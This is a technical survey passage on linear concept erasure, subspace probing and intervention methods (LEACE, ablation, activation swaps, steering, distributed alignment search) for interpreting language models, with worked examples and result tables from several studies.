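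An oblique projection can lengthen an activation, unlike an orthogonal one. LEACE turns (1, −1), of length 1.41, into (1.8, −0.2), of length 1.81. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the activations in some models grew without limit. They solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection where necessary. Any such mixture still erases the label, because both projections map C_XY to zero.

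Removing the first principal component is the worst choice in the table because it changes the activations a lot but leaves most of the label information. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compares LEACE with removing principal components as ways to erase information about a text's source or language from document embeddings, which represent each text as one vector. LEACE helped more when the first principal component held a large share of the variance, presumably because that component largely reflected the source or language. Removing principal components gave less consistent gains and greatly reduced performance on MTEB, a broad set of tests for embeddings.

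### Five estimators on BERT and HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues compared logistic regression, discriminant analysis, PCA of class averages, the cross-covariance decomposition and LEACE. Each cell gives retention, then leakage, as percentages. The last row gives the accuracy using all activations and the share of the most common class.

| subspace | gender (BERT) | profession (BERT) | speech sound (HuBERT) | speaker (HuBERT) |
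|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| PCA of class averages | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| cross-covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
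| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| ideal | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

All five methods retain almost all the information about gender, so retention can't be used to choose between them, but their leakage differs clearly. A new classifier still identifies gender 98.7% of the time after the logistic regression direction is removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE. Speech sounds show the same redundancy, since logistic regression retains 87.0% and leaks 85.6%.

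LEACE matches discriminant analysis on retention and the cross-covariance decomposition on leakage almost exactly, because it computes the same scores as discriminant analysis, using C⁻¹C_XY, and removes the same directions as the cross-covariance decomposition, given by C_XY. In the two-coordinate example, it likewise has the 85% retention of (1, 9) and the 50% leakage of (1, 1).

Purity and interference follow the same pattern. The other label is gender for the profession subspace, and speech sound for the speaker subspace:

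| subspace | profession: purity | profession: interference | speaker: purity | speaker: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 13.5 | 0.8 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| discriminant analysis | 26.6 | 0.8 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| PCA of class averages | 0.8 | 14.8 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| cross-covariance | 0.8 | 15.2 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 26.6 | 15.1 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| ideal | 46.5 | 0.9 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

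Removing profession with LEACE raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Many professions have far more of one gender, so the average activations of different professions probably differ partly by gender, and removing these differences also removes some gender information. Logistic regression avoids this loss of gender information but leaves much of the profession information in place. In the HuBERT data, where every speaker produces most speech sounds, removing the speaker subspace hardly affects how well those sounds are recognized.

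Overall, LEACE is the best of the five for describing a label with one subspace. Its interference on professions shows that thoroughly removing one label can also remove information about another label correlated with it.

### Erasure on new data

LEACE guarantees zero covariance between activations and labels only on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a logistic probe fully trained on that data must then give every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Such a probe will therefore never detect leakage on the fitting data.

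How well erasure works on new data depends on how well the fitting data determine C_XY. In the earlier example of 500 inputs with 4,096 coordinates, the estimated mean difference was far from the true one. Removing the estimated direction reduces the distance between the true class means only from 2 to 1.89, so a classifier trained on enough new data could still reach 83% accuracy, compared with 84% before erasure.

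This probably explains much of the leakage above the ideal values in Naowarat and colleagues' results. After LEACE, gender leakage was 58.6% in the original BERT and 68.5% in the fine-tuned models, while the most common gender made up 53.5%. For speech sounds, leakage was about 22 percentage points above the ideal value.

Speakers were the hardest case because the test used new voices. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same data that they used to train the classifiers, leakage fell to 2.7%, the share of the most common speaker. They then fitted it on 1,172 speakers from another part of the corpus, instead of 40, and varied the number of directions:

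| directions | retention | leakage | purity | interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

With 40 directions, using many more speakers reduced leakage from 54.4% to 39.7%. Reducing it to 6.9% took 500 of HuBERT's 768 directions. At that size, a classifier could identify speech sounds about 70% of the time from the speaker subspace, and still 83% of the time from what remained outside it. Removing 700 directions seriously damaged the information about speech sounds. So the 40 directions that distinguish one group of speakers are a poor guide to how HuBERT represents voices in general. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other labels that have no fixed list of classes, such as faces.

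### What linear erasure leaves behind

Nonlinear predictors can sometimes still recover the class when the class means are equal. They can't in the two-coordinate example, because the remaining quantity, x₁ − x₂, has the same Gaussian distribution in both classes. But if x₁ had a variance of 9 in class +1 and 1 in class −1, then after LEACE x₁ − x₂ would have a mean of zero in both classes but a variance of 10 in class +1 and 2 in class −1. Assigning values further than about 2 from zero to class +1, and the rest to class −1, would classify 68% of inputs correctly.

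*MANCE* (2026) follows LEACE with another projection that removes the two directions along which the class variances differ most. It treats smaller variance differences as noise. A further step targets the class information that nonlinear classifiers can still recover.

Matching the classes' full covariance matrices is harder. Quadratic LEACE matches them by applying a different transformation to each class, but *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) warns that this can add label information. For example, image data lie inside a cube because each pixel value has a fixed range. The transformations turn this cube into a differently shaped box for each class, and a flexible network may learn to recognise the shapes. The paper's alternative applies one projection to every input, which adds no label information but removes only some of what a quadratic classifier could use.

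Belrose and colleagues note that erasers designed to defeat one kind of nonlinear predictor have failed against others. They conjecture that hiding a label from every nonlinear predictor without destroying the activations is intractable unless a researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form.

Linear erasure can also leave the label readable within subgroups. Suppose that, along some direction, female nurses score higher than male nurses, and female surgeons score lower than male surgeons by the same amount. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same overall mean, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a linear classifier trained only on nurses could use the direction to predict gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this by requiring zero covariance between the activations and the label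 within each subgroup.

Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies suggests that the problem matters in practice. They measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified people's professions for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This happened even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those activations across all the biographies.

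These accuracies do not show whether the model uses the label. Even when leakage is at chance, the model may still use it, because linear erasure removes only what a linear predictor can read, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and may use what remains.

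## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

To test whether a model uses a subspace, a researcher edits the activations inside that subspace while the model is running. The later layers continue from the edited values, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unedited run. The subspace comes from any of the earlier methods and stays fixed during the test. (Researchers can also train a subspace on the results of interventions, which raises problems of its own.)

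### Four interventions

Let V hold k perpendicular unit directions as columns, and write an activation x and the average activation x̄ as columns too. A researcher can ablate the subspace, keep only the subspace, swap its content between two inputs, or add a vector v along it:

| test | edited activation | outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| ablate | x − VVᵀ(x − x̄) | how much performance falls |
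| keep only | x̄ + VVᵀ(x − x̄) | how much performance remains |
| swap | x_base + VVᵀ(x_source − x_base) | how often the output becomes the one the source predicts |
| add a vector | x + αv | how much the target behaviour changes |

Swapping is an interchange intervention, often called patching, and adding a vector is called steering. An oblique projection, such as the one in LEACE, can replace VVᵀ. The first two edits use the average activation because the later layers take uncentred activations as input. Setting the scores to zero could push an activation far from any value the model normally produces, and the resulting damage would be poor evidence about the label.

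The procedure is the same for all four:

1. Fit the subspace on one set of inputs, and choose the layer and token position on a second set.
2. Choose an outcome on which the hypothesis makes a prediction. The difference in log-probability between two candidate answers is more sensitive than accuracy, because it also registers changes too small to alter the answer.
3. On new inputs, measure the outcome without any edit and after editing the whole activation. These two results give the range within which the subspace can have an effect.
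4. Edit only the subspace and measure the outcome again.
5. Repeat with a random subspace, the leading principal components and a subspace fitted to an unrelated label, all of rank k.
6. Measure behaviour that should not change, such as accuracy on other tasks or prediction loss on ordinary text.

Comparing the fitted subspace with both random and PCA controls tests whether the size of the edit could explain the damage from ablation. A random subspace of rank 10 in 4,096 dimensions holds on average 0.24% of the variance, so ablating it hardly changes the activations. The first 10 principal components hold as much variance as any 10 directions can. If ablating the fitted subspace does more damage than ablating the random one but less than ablating the principal components, the size of the edit could explain the difference. If it does more damage than ablating either control, the size of the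 edit can't be the only cause.

If ablating the subspace hurts performance much more than the controls do, the model depends on something in the subspace at that layer, which may be a property correlated with the label. If ablation has no effect, the model does not depend on the subspace at that layer, but it may use a redundant copy of the label elsewhere or have finished using the label in an earlier layer. A leakage test helps distinguish these cases.

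If the model still performs the task when we keep only the subspace, that is strong evidence that the subspace is sufficient for the task on those inputs. Failure is only weak evidence against it, because the test also removes everything else the model needs to produce an answer. The test works best on inputs that share a template, since the average activation then preserves their common structure.

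Swapping tests the most specific prediction, which is that the output should change to one particular answer. If the output changes to that answer, and swapping control subspaces of equal rank does not have this effect, the subspace carries information that can determine the answer. If the output does not change to that answer, swapping the whole activation shows whether the problem is the subspace or the choice of layer.

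Steering is an easier test to pass. Adding a large enough vector can push activations outside their usual range and change the output through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary inputs. A positive result therefore shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. A null result is weak evidence unless it holds at several strengths α.

### A model that reads only the second coordinate

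Suppose the activations in the two-coordinate example feed a model that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. If a positive output counts as class +1, the model classifies 84% of inputs correctly. x₁ predicts the label correctly for 63% of inputs, although the model does not use it.

In the swap, the base activation is (−1, −1), with output −1, and the source activation is (−5, 1), with output 1. If the swap transfers everything the model uses, the output should change from −1 to 1.

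| direction | label accuracy | model accuracy after ablation | output after the swap | output change per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 63% | 84% | −1 | 0 |
| first principal component | 65% | 79% | −1.46 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 74% | 50% | −2 | 0.71 |
| (1, 9) | 85% | 38% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| x₂ | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Swapping along (1, 1) moves the output in the wrong direction. The sum x₁ + x₂ is −4 for the source and −2 for the base, so the swap subtracts 1 from each coordinate of the base and gives (−2, −2). The sum is lower for the source because its very low x₁, which the model ignores, outweighs its higher x₂. Swapping along (1, 9) gives (−0.83, 0.54), which brings the output much closer to the correct value.

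The result also holds on average across random pairs of inputs. Before any swap, the average squared difference between the two outputs is 4. Swapping along (1, 1) increases the average squared distance from the source's output to 5, while swapping along (1, 9) reduces it to 0.24. Reading the score with (1, 9) and writing it along (1, 1) reduces it to 0.20. Swapping along (1, 1) works perfectly between the two class averages, so a direction that works for averages can still fail for individual inputs.

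Ablation results can also be hard to interpret. Removing (1, 1) reduces the model's accuracy to chance, but it also changes the output to (x₂ − x₁)/2, which depends on a coordinate the model previously ignored. After removing (1, 9), the model is right only 38% of the time, while a new classifier trained on the same edited activations reaches 62%, because the remaining information about the label has the opposite sign from the one the model uses.

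Accuracy alone is a poor outcome measure. For example, with only the first principal component kept, the model still classifies 65% of inputs correctly, but its average outputs for the two classes shrink from ±1 to ±0.14.

### What ablation can establish

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues were among the first to test how erasing a property changes a model's behaviour (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

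| property | probe accuracy | directions removed | word accuracy after removal | after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

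A probe could identify the start of a phrase about as accurately as it could other properties (always guessing the most common label gives 59% accuracy), but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result is enough to show that a probe can find information the model doesn't need.

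That conclusion applies only to the final layer and to visible words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When they masked the words, removing information about the end of a phrase lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

The result for grammatical relations is the least informative, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys almost all the information in them, as the random control confirms. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as additional inputs and fine-tuned its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other information. Even the 92.7% slightly overstates the recovery, because adding labels and fine-tuning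 improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points. LEACE would need to remove at most 44 directions for the 45 parts of speech, instead of 585, which would make the test much more selective.

Experiments on language subspaces show why a random control is not enough. Zhao and colleagues proposed that information about the input language interferes with mathematical reasoning in the middle layers, and that suppressing that information improves the answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea using the same maths problems in 11 languages. They fitted subspaces on 7,500 problems and tested them on 250 from another collection.

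One of their subspaces comes from the average activation of each language, much like PCA of class averages. The other comes from PCA of each translation's deviation from the average across all translations of the problem. They removed 10 directions from the middle of each model and applied a probe trained before the edit to recognise the language. Its accuracy had been 100%, and chance is about 9%:

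| model | language averages | translation differences | ordinary PCA | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Removing ordinary principal components, which are found without language labels, disrupted the old probe about as much as removing the language subspaces did. With only the random control, the language subspaces would have seemed special in three of the four models. The old probe failed because its particular weights relied on the removed directions. None of the edits removed the language information, since newly trained probes were at least 99.7% accurate in every condition tested.

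On the 250 test problems, the subspaces captured only 24 to 45% of the squared distance between two translations, measured at the layer where each model's language averages captured least. In two of the models, ordinary PCA captured slightly more.

Punglia and colleagues then edited Qwen2.5-7B while it read the problems, trying 37 combinations of subspace, rank, edit and strength. Most of them reduced the language component in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it in layers 20 to 27. The table compares the unedited model with the two best settings, which both used language averages:

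| setting | correct | in the problem's language | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| 10 directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| one direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The setting with the most correct answers also made the model switch language in almost a fifth of its responses. Writing the worked examples and answer cue in English, while leaving the problem in its original language, had a similar effect without removing any directions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points across nine languages, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points. The higher accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the removed directions were interfering with reasoning.

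The single direction gave a gain of 1.6 points without this side effect. However, Punglia and colleagues chose it from the 37 settings using the same problems on which they report the gain. They used the PCA and random subspaces only for the capture and probe tests, so an unrelated direction might have produced the same small improvement.

### Swapping content between inputs

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used swaps to study how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt for Llama-3-8B contained 12 example pairs for one of 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a query. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples followed no consistent relation.

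They computed the cross-covariance between the activations at the query token and the target labels, and kept enough left singular vectors to account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. At layer 30, this gave a subspace of 73 directions out of 4,096. They then replaced the corrupted prompt's scores in this subspace with those from the clean prompt.

| activation at layer 30 | accuracy | share of the gap restored |
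|---|---|---|
| corrupted prompt | 40.0% | 0% |
| everything outside the subspace from the clean prompt | 40.0% | 0% |
| the 73 directions from the clean prompt | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| everything from the clean prompt | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| clean prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

A second experiment ran the model on the same entity under two relations and replaced the part of one run's activations that lay in the subspace with the corresponding part from the other run. The answer changed to the one for the injected relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal rank, 3.3% for a subspace fitted to unrelated relations, and 2.5% with no edit. The rank of the edit therefore can't explain the effect. Seventy-three principal components would have been a more demanding control than either of the other subspaces, because they would have transferred more of the difference between the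 two runs.

These results show that the subspace carries information that determines the answer, but not what that information is. Tang and colleagues interpret it as a representation of the task, but it may simply be the answer, since only one layer follows layer 30 and the source run has already processed the same query or entity. Using a different entity in the source run would distinguish the two explanations. Swapping the subspace from a prompt about France into one about Japan should produce "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation between countries and capitals, and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

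The zero effect of the other 4,023 directions is also less surprising because removing the full cross-covariance subspace prevents linear predictors from recovering the labels from the activations on the fitting data. The model's computation after layer 30 may be nearly linear too.

A fixed dictionary of labelled vectors can replace the source run. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built such a dictionary for a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that occurs once. Earlier research had mapped the attention heads that perform this task and found that they rely on three attributes: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

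For each value of each attribute, the supervised feature is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. The sum of the three relevant features and the overall average should approximate the activation:

x ≈ x̄ + u_single + u_repeated + u_order.

These are the centred class averages that PCA of class averages decomposes. They separate the three attributes only if the attributes vary independently across prompts. Otherwise, part of one attribute's effect ends up in another's average.

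Makelov and colleagues applied three tests to groups of attention heads with the same role. In the keep-only test, they replaced the activations with the approximation above. In the ablation test, they removed the approximation and left the average plus the approximation error. For both, they measured the difference in log-probability between the two names, which averaged about 3.3 in the unedited model. In the third test, they changed one attribute by adding its new feature and subtracting its old one, as in

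x + u_Mary − u_Anna.

They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as when they inserted the real activation from a prompt with the new name. This is stricter than checking whether the output changes. They also used probes for the other two attributes to check for side effects.

The supervised features passed all three tests, so they serve as a benchmark for features found without labels. Standard sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence also did well on the keep-only and ablation tests, but were much worse at changing one attribute without changing the others. Two newer designs came close to the supervised features. A subspace can therefore contain everything the task needs without separating the attributes in a way that allows selective edits.

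Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original activation each of those edits removed, because an edit could succeed by overwriting the whole activation, which would not be evidence of separate attributes. The method's main limitation is that it needs templated prompts and a list of attributes that the model is already known to use.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of detection and steering, uses the same directions for both. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, it fits directions to 144 texts, half of which express the concept, and tests detection on about 72 other texts, including difficult cases that use a related word in another sense.

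To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the model's activations while it answered 10 instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

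| method | detection (AUROC) | steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| sparse autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detects each concept raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse. PCA steers about as well as the probe despite much worse detection. Detection scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a steering direction. They also depend heavily on vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words reaches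 0.914.

The PCA direction is the first principal component of the activations on only the texts that express the concept, but adding the other texts made no significant difference. The sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because the automatic descriptions of their features were inaccurate. ReFT-r1, which trains its direction partly on the results of steering, did best among the methods that add a vector, but did much worse than prompting on the larger model.

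Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layer of each model, the concept also became less evident beyond a certain strength. Reporting results only at the strength that produced the most concept-related text would hide both problems. Steering can also change behaviours unrelated to the target, so *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares five steering methods by how well they balance effectiveness against these side effects.

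### Mean differences and probe weights

Several researchers have concluded that mean differences steer better than probe weights. Im and Li (2025) give a theoretical argument for this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Given pairs of activations with and without a behaviour, they look for the single vector that, when added to all the activations without the behaviour, minimises the average squared distance to their partners. That vector is the mean of the paired differences, because the mean minimises squared error. The theorem concerns distances between activations and does not cover the effect on the model's output.

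Adding the full mean difference changes any linear output by exactly the average difference in that output between the classes, and this holds approximately if the later layers are approximately linear. In the two-coordinate example, adding (2, 2) raises the output by 2 whether the model uses x₁ or x₂. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe weights, (0.31, 2.81), raises it by 2.81 if the model uses x₂ but by only 0.31 if it uses x₁. Probe weights can therefore steer better if they match the direction the model uses, but the mean difference is safer when the researcher doesn't know that direction.

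Im and Li also compared the methods on Llama-7B-Chat, using two-option multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth seeking. Averaged over the behaviours, the model chose the target answer 75% of the time with the mean difference, 57% with the probe and 53% with PCA of paired differences. The probe's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and they multiplied each vector by at most 3, so some of the gap between the two may come from length rather than direction.

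Two other comparisons avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues gave all directions unit length and tuned their strength separately, and the mean difference still did better. The 2023 project *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* added vectors of equal length to Llama-2-7b-chat to make its text more or less pleasant. Logistic regression was the best classifier, with about 83% accuracy, but steered much worse than most other methods in later layers. Removing its direction barely changed the accuracy of a newly trained classifier, whereas removing the mean difference greatly reduced it.

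The project attributes the poor steering to spurious correlations in the training data. Another possible explanation is that the probe's readout weights differ from the pattern, which is how activations vary with the label, so moving an activation along the weights does not imitate a change in the label. Under either explanation, the probe could still read the label correctly.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found that mean differences and probe weights differed much less. They steered four models towards 10 simple topics, such as coffee or yoga, and checked whether the topic word appeared in the continuation. The two methods gave similar directions, and steering with either took large edits to succeed, although every probe had classified its test data perfectly. The training method may explain the similarity. A probe that starts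 from zero first moves along the mean difference, as Im and Li also point out, and may stay close to it if the classes are easy to separate.

Directions derived from the model's output weights worked better than either on these topics. This fits the two-coordinate example, in which the best direction to add is the one the model uses. These directions were nearly perpendicular to some of the other successful ones, which shows that successful steering does not identify a unique direction. As before, prompting gave a better balance between success and coherent text than any of the edits.

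The evidence mostly favours the mean difference for steering, especially over probes trained long enough to move away from it. It does not have the same advantage for swaps, where (1, 1) did worse than (1, 9) because its scores contained more noise. A researcher who already has a probe can convert its weights to a pattern before steering.

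## Fitting the subspace by intervention, and false positives

A researcher can use a swap to test a fixed subspace or to train one. During training, gradient descent adjusts the subspace's directions until swapping along them changes the output as intended. The trained subspace therefore has a causal effect, at least on the training inputs, but the model may not use it when nobody intervenes.

### Distributed alignment search

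Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It starts from a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables that the network might implement. To fit a subspace for one variable:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of directions k.
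2. Draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Run the causal model on the base, but set the variable to its value on the source. The resulting output is the target.
3. Start with k random perpendicular unit directions as the columns of V.
4. Run the network on both inputs, swap the source's content along V into the base activation, and let the later layers continue.
5. Compute the loss, −log p(target), and adjust V by a gradient step, keeping its columns perpendicular and the network's weights frozen.
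6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 over many pairs. Then measure swap accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the edited network produces the target.

For several variables, DAS learns one rotation of the whole activation space and gives each variable its own block of rotated coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden coordinates are

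h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Swapping the value of p should change the output to "true". Replacing h₁ alone gives a sum of 1.54, which is still "false". Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88, which is "true", because the score on that direction equals p exactly.

A probe's labels describe inputs, while a DAS target describes what the output should become after an edit. In the two-coordinate example, discriminant analysis returns (1, 9) whichever coordinate the model reads, because it never uses the model's output. DAS returns the coordinate the model reads if the direction is trained to make the output after the swap equal the source's output. The drawback is that the researcher needs a hypothesis about how the variable affects the output.

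DAS does not learn k, the number of directions in the subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate k and keeps the best one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns k through a mask.

### What perfect swap accuracy can hide

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A causal model with one variable for each pair's equality reached a swap accuracy of 100% in the first layer. The best alignment with raw coordinates reached 73%. A rival causal model that stored only the identity of the first object never exceeded 55%, close to chance (50%). These figures come from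 the training pairs and the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat too high.

Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 directions in layer 9 that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, again with a swap accuracy of 100%. A second search inside this subspace found directions for the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of 98%. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search inside an equality subspace of the small network did no better than chance. A subspace with perfect swap accuracy therefore contains enough information to determine a variable, but the network may not have computed that variable yet.

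DAS can also succeed when the network has no learned structure. On frozen networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance, swap accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, but not when it was small. A large activation space contains many random mechanisms, and gradient descent can find one that happens to change the output in the right way.

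### Minimal viable subspaces

Researchers use DAS to look for the variables of a hypothesised causal model. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, look for the smallest subspace that preserves everything the language model needs for a task, which they call a minimal viable subspace. They apply the keep-only edit at every token position of one layer, taking the average activation from unrelated text. They train the directions to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the edited and unedited models' predictions for the next token after the prompt. Because the target is the language model's own output, fitting requires neither correct answers nor a causal model, and a subspace that fits well also reproduces the language model's mistakes. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeat the search at several ranks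 and measure how much accuracy each subspace keeps on new items.

In their task, the model has to judge whether each of 10,720 short arguments is valid. One invalid example is: if the desk is cool, then it is pink; the desk is pink; therefore, it is cool. They fitted subspaces at 15 depths in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

The rank needed to preserve accuracy fell with depth. At layer 22 of Qwen, two of 4,096 directions were enough for near-perfect judgements, and at layer 21 of Gemma, one of 3,840 was enough. Keeping only these directions seriously impaired factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Ablating them reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance but left the other tasks and the prediction of ordinary text largely intact. The results also held for arguments made of invented words and for sentence templates left out of the fitting.

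Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as specialised machinery for logic. A simpler explanation is that the one or two directions encode the verdict on validity. The verdict has only two possible values, so one direction is enough to represent it once earlier layers have computed it. The subspaces appear at about the depth where linear probes can first read validity almost perfectly, and earlier layers need larger ranks, both of which fit this explanation. The directions do not encode the answers "1" and "2" in general, since several of the unimpaired tasks used the same two answers.

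### Comparisons on shared benchmarks

Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL in 2024 to test whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. If an edit gives Paris the continent of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still name French as its language. A method fails if it replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, along with tasks on multiple-choice questions, addition and completing sentences with names. They compared DAS with swapping the whole activation and with methods that start from fixed directions (raw coordinates, principal components or sparse autoencoder features). For the fixed directions, they trained a mask on the same kind of targets as DAS to choose which ones to swap. All the methods except the whole-activation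 swap therefore receive causal supervision, but only DAS uses it to learn the directions.

The multiple-choice tasks separate two variables, the position of the correct answer and the letter the model outputs. Suppose the base question has options A to D, with D correct, and the source has options K to N, with the second one, L, correct. Replacing the base's answer position with the source's should make the model output B, and replacing its answer letter should make it output L.

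The table gives swap accuracy in Gemma-2-2B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer variables come from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the carry variable from two-digit addition.

| directions swapped | answer order | answer letter | carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 31 (35) |
| masked principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 32 (44) |
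| masked raw coordinates | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 33 (43) |
| masked sparse autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 32 (44) |
| whole activation | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 29 (35) |

For answer order, trained directions score 12 points higher than principal components on average, and 7 points higher at the best layer. Some advantage is expected, because DAS optimises the quantity the benchmark measures. Principal components do no better overall than raw coordinates, which is more surprising. They do much worse on a multiple-choice task with only about 100 training examples, probably because components estimated from so few examples are unreliable.

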